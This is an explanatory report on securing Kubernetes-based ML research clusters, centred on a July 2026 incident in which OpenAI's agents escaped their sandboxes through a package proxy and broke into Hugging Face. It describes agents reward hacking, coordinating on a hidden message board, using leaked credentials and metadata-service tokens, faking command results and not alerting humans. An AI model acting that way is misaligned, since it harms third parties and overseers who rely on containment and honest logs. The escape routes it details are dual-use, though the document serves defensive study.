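# Infrastructure hygiene of machine learning research clusters as an alignment safeguard

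## How research clusters run agents, and why their settings matter

Infrastructure hygiene is the routine work of keeping a computer system's settings correct, such as those that control which programs can read which passwords, what each account may do, and which machines can connect to which others. Any organisation that runs servers does some of this, but AI laboratories have a further reason to do it because their machines run agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps. An agent that strays from its task can use a forgotten password as easily as a human intruder can. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to confine them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

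Laboratories train and test agents on clusters, which are groups of machines that engineers manage as one system. Each machine, physical or virtual, is a node. A run is one execution of a training or evaluation job, and it often has thousands of agents working in parallel. Engineers usually manage clusters with Kubernetes, an open-source project. OpenAI hires engineers to scale Kubernetes clusters for its frontier research, according to its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Frontier Clusters Infrastructure*. McKay's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that the company built its research supercomputers on Kubernetes and Microsoft's Azure cloud.

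### One task, from submission to score

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, runs evaluations on a platform called Hawk, whose design it has published in *Architecture*. A researcher starts a job by submitting a configuration file. Hawk checks the file and the researcher's login, then uses Kubernetes to create what the job needs.

That request goes to the control plane, the services that decide what runs in a cluster and who may change it. In Kubernetes, the API server receives requests, and a database called etcd stores all of its data. The scheduler finds pods without a node and assigns each to a suitable one. A program on that node, the kubelet, makes sure the pod's containers run.

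A container is a packaged process with its own view of files and network. A pod, the smallest unit Kubernetes schedules, is one or more containers that share a network address and an identity. All containers on a node also share its kernel, the core of the operating system. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it. On a shared node, that includes other people's pods.

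Hawk gives each job its own namespace, a partition of the cluster with its own names and permissions, and evaluations get a second one for the agent's commands. The job then receives four kinds of thing. (A secret, in what follows, is any password, key or token that grants access; with a capital S it is the Kubernetes object that stores one.)

| The job receives | The Kubernetes object | What Hawk puts in it |
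|---|---|---|
| An identity | A service account, under which a pod makes requests to the control plane. Rules for role-based access control (RBAC) say which identity may do what to which objects. | One account per job, tied to a role in Amazon's cloud |
| Secrets | A Secret | API keys, common environment variables, and any secrets the researcher supplies |
| Files | A container image, plus a ConfigMap for settings that are not confidential | The evaluation's configuration and the connection details for the cluster |
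| Network access | A network policy, which lists permitted connections | Egress (outgoing traffic) to the job's sandboxes, the cluster's name service, the API server and external services |

All this goes to the runner, the pod that conducts the evaluation. The runner sends the task to the model, which runs on other machines. The runner then passes each command from the model to a sandbox, an environment meant to confine the code an agent runs, and returns the output to the model until the agent finishes or uses up its budget. In Hawk the sandbox is a separate pod with no key for the model, no route to the internet unless someone opens one, and no access to the metadata service, the internal address from which a cloud machine can fetch its own temporary credentials. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* treats the runner as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted.

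The split comes from Inspect, the open-source framework underneath Hawk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built Inspect to run outside the sandbox so that nothing happens inside except on a command from outside, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. A good first check when assessing a cluster is whether the evaluation loop and the agent's commands run in the same container. If they do, the agent has access to everything in the table.

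The grader, which turns the agent's work into a score, comes last. In Hawk, the runner handles scoring and can reach every container through the Kubernetes API, so a task's author can keep reference answers or hidden tests in a container with no network access. The runner then writes the log to cloud storage, using short-lived credentials that cover only that job's folder.

In training, unlike in evaluation, an agent's score is also its reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned it, including shortcuts. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes agents that earned rewards by probing the infrastructure around them, and did so more often as a training run progressed. A bad setting in a training cluster can therefore still affect a model's behaviour after the setting is fixed, because the model has already learned from it.

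### Why research clusters tend to be looser

Research clusters run code that agents write as they work, whereas production clusters, which serve customers, mostly run software that engineers wrote and reviewed beforehand. AISI found it hard to predict which tools an agent would need, and found existing sandboxes too restrictive for its tests. Some ran Python code safely but cut the agent off from the internet or from files. The easy solution is to give the agent more access than its task turns out to require.

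OpenAI's research environment is an example. Before July 2026, each run had its own containers, usually with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. Some workloads had no internet access, and others had limited browsing. Packages came through a package proxy, an internal server that fetches and caches them so that workloads need not contact the internet. Such a server can give a workload transitive access, meaning access through another service to what the workload cannot reach itself. Many workloads logged in to the proxy with the same credential, which is convenient when there are thousands of containers that each last only minutes. However, runs that share a credential cannot be distinguished by login in the proxy's records, and withdrawing the credential stops work for everyone who uses it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads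 on 5 and 6 July, after agents had misused it.

Settings also drift. OpenAI attributes accidental gaps in production environments to human error, to unrelated changes that add up over days or weeks, and to people who change something without knowing that the system's security depends on it. Research clusters presumably have more of these gaps, since their experiments change constantly. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* notes that several teams commonly share one cluster and that their workloads often need to communicate. Kubernetes has no built-in concept of a tenant, so the operator has to separate teams by combining other features.

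Capability tests deliberately remove a further layer of protection. ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the July incident, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block such work in its products, because they would hide much of what the model can do. It also ran without the products' system prompts and automatic review of risky commands. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the task to less than one percent of the baseline. Without those restraints, containment depends more on the cluster's own settings, which are often looser.

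Tightening cluster settings slows research, which helps explain why laboratories put it off. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. Many workloads involving Astra, its upcoming model, were still on hold.

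Research clusters tend to have looser settings, but this is only a tendency. The Hugging Face systems that the agents entered were production systems, and Hawk, a research platform, is much stricter than Kubernetes with its default settings.

### Three defaults to check first

Kubernetes' default settings suit an organisation running its own software in its own pods, but three of them deserve attention when the pods run an agent's software.

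Kubernetes allows all traffic to and from the pods in a namespace that has no network policy, according to the *Network Policies* page for Kubernetes 1.36, which a newer version has since replaced. A sandbox in such a namespace can connect to a database, a package server or another team's sandbox, and to the internet if the surrounding network allows it. To prevent this, an administrator can apply a policy that selects every pod in the namespace and permits no traffic, then add policies that allow the connections the work needs.

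This remedy can fail in two ways. Kubernetes relies on a separate network plugin to enforce policies, and if the plugin does not support them, Kubernetes accepts the policy but it has no effect. The standard network policy also cannot set a default for all namespaces at once, so each new namespace starts open. A platform that creates namespaces for every job therefore has to include the policy in its job template, as Hawk does.

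The second default is that Kubernetes assigns every pod a service account and automatically mounts a token for it among the pod's files. The pod gets the namespace's default account unless someone chooses another. With RBAC on, the default account can do little more than discover what the API offers, according to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*. But if an engineer grants that account a permission for the sake of one pod, every pod in the namespace that uses the account gains it too. This breaks the principle of least privilege, under which each identity gets only the permissions its task needs.

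Since version 1.22 these tokens have been short-lived, and Kubernetes revokes them soon after it deletes the pod. A copied token soon stops working, but an agent can still use the token for as long as its pod runs. To keep the token out of a pod, an operator sets `automountServiceAccountToken` to false on the service account or on the pod. If the two settings differ, the pod's takes precedence, as Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* explains, so checking only the service accounts can miss a pod that has turned the token back on.

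Third, Kubernetes stores Secrets unencrypted in its etcd database unless an operator configures encryption at rest. The values are encoded in base64, which anyone can reverse and which, Kubernetes cautions, adds no confidentiality over plain text. On a managed service, the cloud provider operates the control plane and secures the database's machines and disks, as Datadog Security Labs' *Kubernetes security fundamentals part 8* points out, so the customer depends on the provider's procedures. Encryption at rest helps against someone who obtains the database's storage or a backup of it, but a pod that is given the Secret still receives it in readable form, as a file or an environment variable.

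The open network is probably the most serious of the three for a sandboxed agent, since the agent can exploit it without a second mistake. The token is useful only if someone has granted it permissions, and the unencrypted database only if the agent can get into it. The Kubernetes project itself does not rely on its general defaults for agents. Its *Agent Sandbox* includes a policy for admission control, the checks that accept or reject a pod or other object before the cluster creates it. The policy rejects any sandbox that shares its node's network or runs without gVisor, a software layer between the sandbox and the node's kernel.

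### In what sense hygiene is an alignment safeguard

Infrastructure hygiene limits how much a misaligned action can accomplish. OpenAI defines alignment as the work of making AI systems behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight, and hygiene contributes to that only through its effect on what training rewards. Hygiene belongs with the security measures that limit what AI systems can access or affect, which OpenAI lists as a safeguard alongside monitoring and alignment.

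Access control works regardless of what the model intends. If an agent requests another team's Secret and its service account lacks permission to read it, the API server rejects the request whether the agent has misread its instructions, is reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend), or has a hidden plan. Nobody has to work out which is the case, whereas alignment training and monitoring both depend on people or other models judging the agent's behaviour correctly.

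The protection does not control what an agent does within the systems it may legitimately reach. METR says of its own platform that "isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." Correct settings also cannot remove a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the vendor when someone first exploits it. The July incident involved zero-days in the package proxy. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that the incident also involved service accounts with more permissions than they should have had. Routine permission reviews are meant to catch excessive permissions like these.

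### The July 2026 incident in outline

These dates, all in 2026, come from OpenAI, Willison and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

- 8–26 May: Agents in training runs write files to OpenAI's package proxy, use them as a message board, and reach the internet through the proxy.
- 26 June–6 July: Agents gain administrator control of the proxy. It fails on 4 July; OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it.
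- 8 July: Agents in cybersecurity evaluations reach the internet through the rebuilt proxy. Between then and 19 July, agents also gain administrator control of a cluster inside OpenAI.
- 10 July: An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials.
- 11–13 July: Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, run code on 41 workers, obtain administrator-equivalent access to a Kubernetes cluster and download four private code repositories.
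- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, not yet knowing which model drove it.
- 19–21 July: OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity on the 19th, connects it to Hugging Face on the 20th and discloses the incident on the 21st.

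## Deciding what to defend against: agents that look for shortcuts

In the July incident, OpenAI had set agents exercises in exploiting flaws in test software, and they broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Anyone securing a research cluster therefore has to treat the workload itself as a possible intruder, which ordinary security plans don't do.

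### The workload as an intruder

A threat model describes who or what might harm a system, what access they start with and what they want. For a company's servers, it usually includes an outside attacker who has to break in and a careless employee who already has access and does damage by mistake. An agent also starts with access, as the employee does, but its skill is more like the attacker's.

| | Outside attacker | Careless employee | Agent looking for a shortcut |
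|---|---|---|---|
| Starting access | None, or a stolen login | A valid login | A container, a command line, and the credentials and services that came with the task |
| Why it crosses a boundary | Money, secrets or sabotage | Haste or ignorance | The task is blocked, or an easier route scores as well |
| What it does when refused | Looks for another way in if the target is worth it | Usually asks someone | Often keeps trying until its budget runs out |
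| How many at once | Usually a small group | One | Up to tens of thousands of copies |

In an early case at OpenAI, a task that was unintentionally impossible was enough to make an agent look for a workaround. On 8 May, during a training run, the agent had to complete a spreadsheet, and the task pointed to documents on Google Drive. The agent could not open them because it had no internet access. After reasoning at length, it tried to reach them through the package proxy, one of the few tools it had, but failed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the proxy asking whether any other agent could supply it.

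Neither agent was after anything a thief would want, which makes such targets hard to foresee. An agent with a blocked task may have more use for the grader's code, the reference answers, the records of other agents' attempts, or any service that could fetch a missing file than for customer data or model weights. These targets also belong on the list of things to protect, even though a defender who ranks assets by their value to criminals will put customer data and model weights at the top.

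The number of agents matters as much as their motives. OpenAI warns organisations not to assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or proceeds one step at a time. Agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own, so a security review that scores each fault separately will tend to rate some too low. For example, a readable password for an account with few permissions may seem harmless, but one agent could find the password and another could find a way to give the account more permissions.

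### Tasks that no model could solve

ExploitGym, the evaluation that the agents were taking, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI found that, across many attempts, no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

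A task that no model has solved may still be possible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. That exceeds the share that no model has solved, so either the estimate is too high or some of the recorded solutions took another route. Whether a task is impossible or only unsolved makes little difference to a defender, because an agent that is making no progress has the same reason to look elsewhere in both cases. OpenAI found that the chance of joining the board and the attack could rise with the difficulty of the task.

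The chance also rose with reasoning effort. OpenAI gave its agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products allow, to measure the most that the models could do. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the board. This may be partly because an agent that runs for days has more time to stumble on something. But OpenAI also reports that the models rarely gave up on a task and often turned to less legitimate approaches as time went on. In either case, the reasoning budget affects security, so an evaluator who raises it should check whether the cluster is still secure enough.

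The obvious remedy, to stop setting impossible tasks, is much harder to apply in training than in evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test its Claude models for hacking ability to confirm beforehand that every challenge is solvable in principle. This is sensible for an evaluation, where someone can review a fixed list of tasks. OpenAI says that at the scale of its training runs, unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it difficult to ensure that every problem has an intended solution. Some tasks will always be broken, so the cluster has to stay secure when an agent encounters one.

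### How a loose setting becomes a habit

When an agent cheats in an evaluation, it makes the results unreliable, and when it cheats in training, it also earns a reward for doing so. OpenAI gives an example of this.

1. **A fault blocks the task.** An agent had to publish a post on a social media site running inside its test environment and make the post's "updated" time read a particular moment. The interface had no way to set the time.
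2. **The agent finds a loose setting.** It searched its surroundings and discovered that its browser ran with root privileges, which means full administrative control. The agent used them to take control of its environment and changed the time from there.
3. **The grader rewards the result.** The post now showed the right time, and the agent received a positive reward.
4. **Training strengthens the habit.** Here the rewarded behaviour included searching the environment for excess privileges and using them, so both became more likely.

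The next time a tool is missing, the model is more likely to search. If it finds another loose setting, it may earn another reward, which would strengthen the habit.

Fixing either fault would have changed what the agent learned. If the site had offered a field for the time, the agent would have learned to fill in a form. If the browser had run as an ordinary user, the search would probably have earned no reward, so training would not have reinforced it. The second fix is more practical because it works even if nobody notices that the task is broken.

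In another of OpenAI's examples, the task was hard but not obviously faulty. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but could compare its outputs with those of a hidden copy. A weakness in the set-up let the agent write files into the environment that held the copy. The agent used this to read the original, submitted the code unchanged and got the reward. Keeping reference material where the agent can neither read nor write protects against this, and METR's Hawk platform allows it.

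The evidence that this loop operates at scale is inconclusive. OpenAI measured the rise in infrastructure probing by reviewing the chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts) from one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack. The rise is consistent with the loop, but a model might also probe more simply because it is becoming more capable.

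An experiment at Anthropic comes closer to showing cause. Researchers there deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. They then put the model into simulated scenarios, some of which drew on the July incident. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked internal and third-party infrastructure. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

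The experiment was much harsher than normal training because all 80 of its environments were exploitable. By comparison, Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of its production environments in April, when it froze changes to them for about a month for an overhaul. The problems ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration. The experiment also does not separate faults in a cluster's settings from faults in a grader or task. It supports the general claim that rewarding shortcuts leads to more serious misconduct, and loose permissions are one source of such shortcuts.

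The July incident suggests that the effect can persist after the shortcut is removed. OpenAI had trained its internal research model during the weeks when agents could use the package proxy as a message board and a route to the internet. When engineers switched to a rebuilt proxy on 6 July, the old messages disappeared. By 8 July, agents running that model had devised another way to leave each other notes. OpenAI thinks that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made the idea come more readily.

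Hygiene therefore affects what a model learns as well as what it can reach. A training cluster should have settings at least as strict as an evaluation cluster's, even when its tasks look innocent. An engineer who finds a hole in a training cluster should check which runs earned rewards through it. Sometimes developers need to discard some training. In February, Anthropic rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. It changed the environments responsible and resumed from a copy saved before the model had picked up the behaviour.

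### What METR and Redwood found in the agents' records

OpenAI was investigating its own agents, so it also brought in outsiders. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at its offices between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR values at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

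The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. They could question OpenAI's researchers and ask for more data, but they could not run the internal research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own staff. They asked about the period from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their evidence dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the investigation neither confirms nor refutes the feedback loop. They also did not examine how well the safeguards worked or whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances.

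OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran the internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90 percent took part. Most of these agents had already looked for a way around their tasks, so the figure does not measure how the model behaves in general. But it shows that copies of a model can all fail in the same way, so a defender cannot assume that some of a thousand agents will judge independently and object.

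#### Why they attacked

OpenAI and METR differ on the motive. OpenAI says that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Its analysis covered 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons:

- 97 showed an interest in the grader's code, in information about the grader or in direct access to it.
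- 89 wanted solutions or the records of earlier attempts.
- 66 wanted credentials or shared infrastructure more broadly.
- 25 were following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

Software did the sorting, and METR did not have time to check it in detail. The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact counts.

The agents could have passed without attacking anyone. Within hours of setting up the main board, they had worked out how to generate valid flags, because the benchmark still used its default value for producing them. They held back from submitting those flags because the published paper on ExploitGym led them to expect a second check, in which a model would read each transcript and reject any flag not obtained through the intended flaw. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, which means that hundreds of agents broke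 into another company partly to defeat a control that did not exist. Agents also act on wrong guesses about a system, so an inventory of a cluster's real controls will not predict everything they attack.

#### What they wrote about right and wrong

The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their instructions. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" to justify continuing. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Others were inconsistent about what they objected to. During the hacking campaign, one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed the email as social engineering. METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did.

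Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. Setting up a channel where agents can report exposed credentials and broken tasks takes little work and removes at least the second reason for not reporting.

The agents also tried to deceive, mostly to get past automated checks. At least a fifth clearly expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked command results, all of which appeared to be small tests. METR found that the agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but showed only rare, weak signs of trying to evade people. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. It also says that none of the manipulation it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors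 use. That is hard to reconcile with the faked results in METR's copies unless METR and OpenAI examined different records. A threat model should allow for an agent that falsifies the record of its actions to get past a grader.

METR acknowledges that these findings are weaker because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, did most of the transcript reading. People could not have read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days. The model sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. The number of agents on the board is fairly reliable because the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. The account of motives is less reliable because it depends on a model's summary of what other models wrote, and a model's stated reasons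 may not be what drives its behavior.

### Infrastructure failure or alignment failure?

Some engineers think this attention to the agents' reasoning is misplaced. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) calls the incident a failure of security operations and blames the package proxy and its shared login, which undid the separation between the agents' containers. Designers of modern browsers assume that hostile code will eventually escape its sandbox, so they limit the damage it can do. On this account, OpenAI put a model trained to find vulnerabilities into an environment built without that assumption. If so, the capability that OpenAI attributes to the model was largely a joint product of the model and its environment.

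In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar reaches a similar conclusion by examining the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. Haldar asks why agents could alter the records of their own actions, and why ordinary network monitoring did not catch the activity sooner.

The engineers are right about much of this. A login shared by many workloads was a bad idea whatever model was using it. OpenAI itself says that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever. But the engineers' case better explains why the attack succeeded than why the agents attempted it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

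Anthropic has moved from one side of this dispute towards the other. Claude models had reached real systems during tests that should have been offline, and in July Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures. By 31 August it was saying they were not only operational issues. On 9 September it withdrew the July assessment, which had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now identifies two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

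Yet Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It accepts the engineers' remedy but rejects the idea that the missing barrier is the whole explanation. These positions are consistent, because a barrier can prevent an accident that has another cause.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute is harder to reconcile with the isolation view. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. This involved no sandbox failure, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Perhaps nobody should connect such a model to the open internet with its safeguards off, but some tasks need the internet, so isolation is not an option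 for them.

### What the propensity figures add

Experiments can separate the two explanations better than incidents can, because researchers can leave a weakness open and change something else. These experiments measure propensity, which is how often a model does something when it has the chance.

OpenAI's preliminary experiments with its production harness and system prompt, mentioned earlier, are one example. OpenAI describes a possible drop of more than 100-fold in attacks on outside infrastructure, and attributes it to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and to Codex's in another.

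The difference that new instructions and tools made suggests that the cluster's weaknesses don't explain everything. But the result doesn't show that the model itself became better aligned, because OpenAI changed the harness around it, and Haldar would count the harness as systems engineering.

In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 percent, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. This is good evidence against the purely infrastructural view, because the weaknesses were still there and the newer model evidently exploited them far less often.

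Siren, a test at Anthropic, gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and places something useful outside. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they then misbehave far less often than earlier models did. These rates may be so much higher than 3.1 percent because reaching outside and misusing what is there are measured separately. Someone responsible for a sandbox should look at how often agents reach outside, because an agent that does so has already passed the barrier, even if it misuses nothing there.

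The rate of harmful actions also depends on the scenario. Anthropic simulated the most serious of its own incidents, making the only solution one that lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of attempts, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent. These rates describe the models in one particular test and shouldn't be assumed to hold on a cluster.

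Running more agents makes defense harder. If 1,000 agents each met a weakness like those in Anthropic's sandbox, a rate of 3.1 percent would mean about 31 of them using something they should not. If agents can communicate, one agent's success may be enough for many to exploit a weakness. In July one agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. The next day the same agent found a way to read files from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds more joined after another agent reproduced it and shared the method. A model less inclined to look for shortcuts still helps, because it leaves people fewer attempts to investigate. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures could cut reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96 percent. The measures they discuss include telling the model the sandbox's rules and giving it a tool to report weaknesses, neither of which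 requires a new model or a rebuilt cluster.

All of these figures are less certain if the model suspects a test, because it might leave a security weakness alone only when it thinks someone is watching. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The figures could also overstate the risk. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so they might be more careful when they think the consequences are real. The evidence on Mythos 5 is less reassuring. When researchers edited its transcript to make the simulation less plausible, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

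Nobody has measured how much these effects distort the results, so a low propensity score is a poor reason to loosen a setting. For a large run, it is safer to assume that at least one agent will try every credential and service it can reach.

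## Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

In a large run, at least one agent is likely to try every credential it can find, so secrets are safest outside the agent's container. Secrets that a task doesn't need accumulate in its container, usually because someone once wanted a job to run without a login prompt. An engineer removing them has six places to check.

### Where secrets lie

| Place | Why teams put secrets there | Safer arrangement |
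|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Nearly all software can read its settings from them | Use them only for settings that are not secret |
| Mounted files | Kubernetes delivers Secrets and service account tokens as files | Mount a secret only in the container that needs it, readable by one user |
| Container images | A build needs a password to download private code, and copying it in is quick | Give the password to that build step alone, and scan the finished image |
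| Logs | By accident: debugging output includes settings or whole requests | Strip secrets before writing the log, and keep logs where agents cannot read them |
| Shared caches | Runs reuse each other's downloads, and secrets come along in configuration files | Require a login to read the cache, separate it by run or team, and clear it afterwards |
| Metadata service | Software on a cloud machine can get credentials without a stored password | Block it from pods, and give the pods that need the cloud their own identity |

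Container images can easily leak secrets because each build step adds a layer. If one step copies in a password and a later step deletes it, the password is still in the earlier layer, and anyone who can download the image can recover it.

Clusters that run agents also keep transcripts, a kind of log that ordinary servers lack. If an agent prints its settings while debugging, the transcript records any passwords in them. Reviewers may then read the transcript, and developers may use it as training data.

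A cache can keep a secret long after the run that wrote it has ended. OpenAI found that on 19 July, agents running a model not involved in the Hugging Face intrusion came across a signing key in the package proxy's cache. Earlier agents had left the key in an area that anyone could read without logging in. The later agents used it to regain administrator control of the proxy.

*Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) describes the secrets an intruder can find in a single pod that serves an AI model on Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service. The pod may hold tokens for the cluster, credentials for the systems that build and deploy software, and access to the cloud account. Sharma and Sedai, security researchers at Microsoft, say this is possible even in a well-configured cluster.

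### Why environment variables are a weak place

An environment variable is a named value, such as a database address, that a program receives when it starts. Programmers like environment variables because code in almost any language can read one in a single line. But every part of the program can read the variable, including parts that have no use for it.

When a program starts another program, the new one normally inherits a copy of all its environment variables. On Linux, other processes running as the same user can usually read them too, and many containers run everything as one user. Crash-reporting tools often copy the variables into their reports, so a password stored in one may end up with an outside company that collects those reports. An agent can also find a secret without looking for one, since listing the environment variables is an ordinary way to debug a failed program.

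The Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest example of the damage. The company's dataset workers, which process files that users upload, had production credentials in their environment. A flaw in that processing let agents read a worker's local files and environment. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, confirms that the agents obtained secrets, tokens and the worker's source code.

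According to OpenAI's timeline, the worker first exposed its environment at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and by 05:04 the credentials were on the agents' message board. The agents had working production credentials for more than eleven hours before they first ran a command of their own on a Hugging Face machine, at 16:07. During that time, a defender watching only for unfamiliar programs would have seen nothing. Agents in other evaluations took the credentials from the board, and one used them to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

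Security guides often recommend storing secrets in mounted files instead of environment variables. Child processes don't automatically receive a file's contents, crash reports are less likely to include them, and Kubernetes can update a mounted Secret without restarting the pod. However, a flaw that lets an intruder read local files may also expose a mounted password. The stronger fix is to open untrusted files in a process that has no production credentials, then pass the results to a separate process that has them. An agent's sandbox should be on the side without credentials.

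### Credentials from the metadata service

A cloud node needs credentials for tasks such as downloading container images, and the metadata service supplies them on request. A pod running on the node can often get the same credentials from the service unless someone blocks its access. Because the credentials belong to the node, they may allow actions that the pod's own identity does not.

In 2024, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz uploaded a model that ran their own code on Hugging Face's inference service, which runs models for users. From there they obtained the node's credentials through the metadata service and could read secrets in the cluster, which might have given them access to other customers' private models. Wiz recommended blocking pods' access to the metadata service and worked with Hugging Face on fixes.

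Two years later, agents running code on Hugging Face's dataset workers again obtained node credentials from a metadata service. Wiz had tested a different part of the company's systems, so the earlier fix may have held where Hugging Face applied it, but it evidently did not cover every pod that handled untrusted files.

Some controls worked in 2026. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, recounts that attempts to make the dataset service itself fetch cloud metadata failed because the service accepted only addresses on an approved list. The list applied only to the service's own fetches and did not stop code inside the pod from connecting directly. Permissions also limited the damage in one case. OpenAI reports that an agent with a node's credentials could read details of that node and its pod, but was refused wider listings and Kubernetes Secrets.

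Monitoring calls to the metadata service is a poor substitute for blocking them, because legitimate software makes them all the time. Sharma and Sedai found that an intruder's requests use the same address and headers as normal ones. In the incident they reconstructed, identity credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived in a pod, so even an immediate alert would have given a person very little time to act.

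Operators can block the instance metadata service in the cloud provider's settings or with a network policy. On Amazon's cloud, for example, they can require the newer version of the service and limit its replies to one network hop, which normally prevents the replies from reaching a pod. Neither method is reliable for a pod that shares its node's network, so admission control should reject any agent pod configured that way.

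Blocking the service breaks any software that relies on the node's credentials. A training job might fail when it next tries to save its progress to cloud storage, possibly hours into the run. An operator therefore has to find every such job and give it its own identity before blocking the service.

### One login for every run

Many of OpenAI's workloads shared a credential for the package proxy. It was meant for installing software, but OpenAI says the agents also used it to build their first message board, without exploiting any vulnerability. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in the proxy to turn the same credential into an administrator credential. Every workload with the shared credential had the starting point for that attack, including those unrelated to cybersecurity.

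Investigators could not tell runs apart by the shared login, so they had to rely on other records. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders still traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation. But to find the container responsible, an investigator has to match requests to containers by time and network address, and a new container may take over an old one's address within minutes.

Revoking a shared credential interrupts everyone who uses it, so an operator who suspects one agent has a reason to delay. When OpenAI took the proxy offline on 5 July, it also revoked the agents' credentials, and cybersecurity evaluations did not resume until 7 July. Rebuilding the proxy probably accounts for much of that delay, so the two days don't show how much disruption replacing a credential causes by itself.

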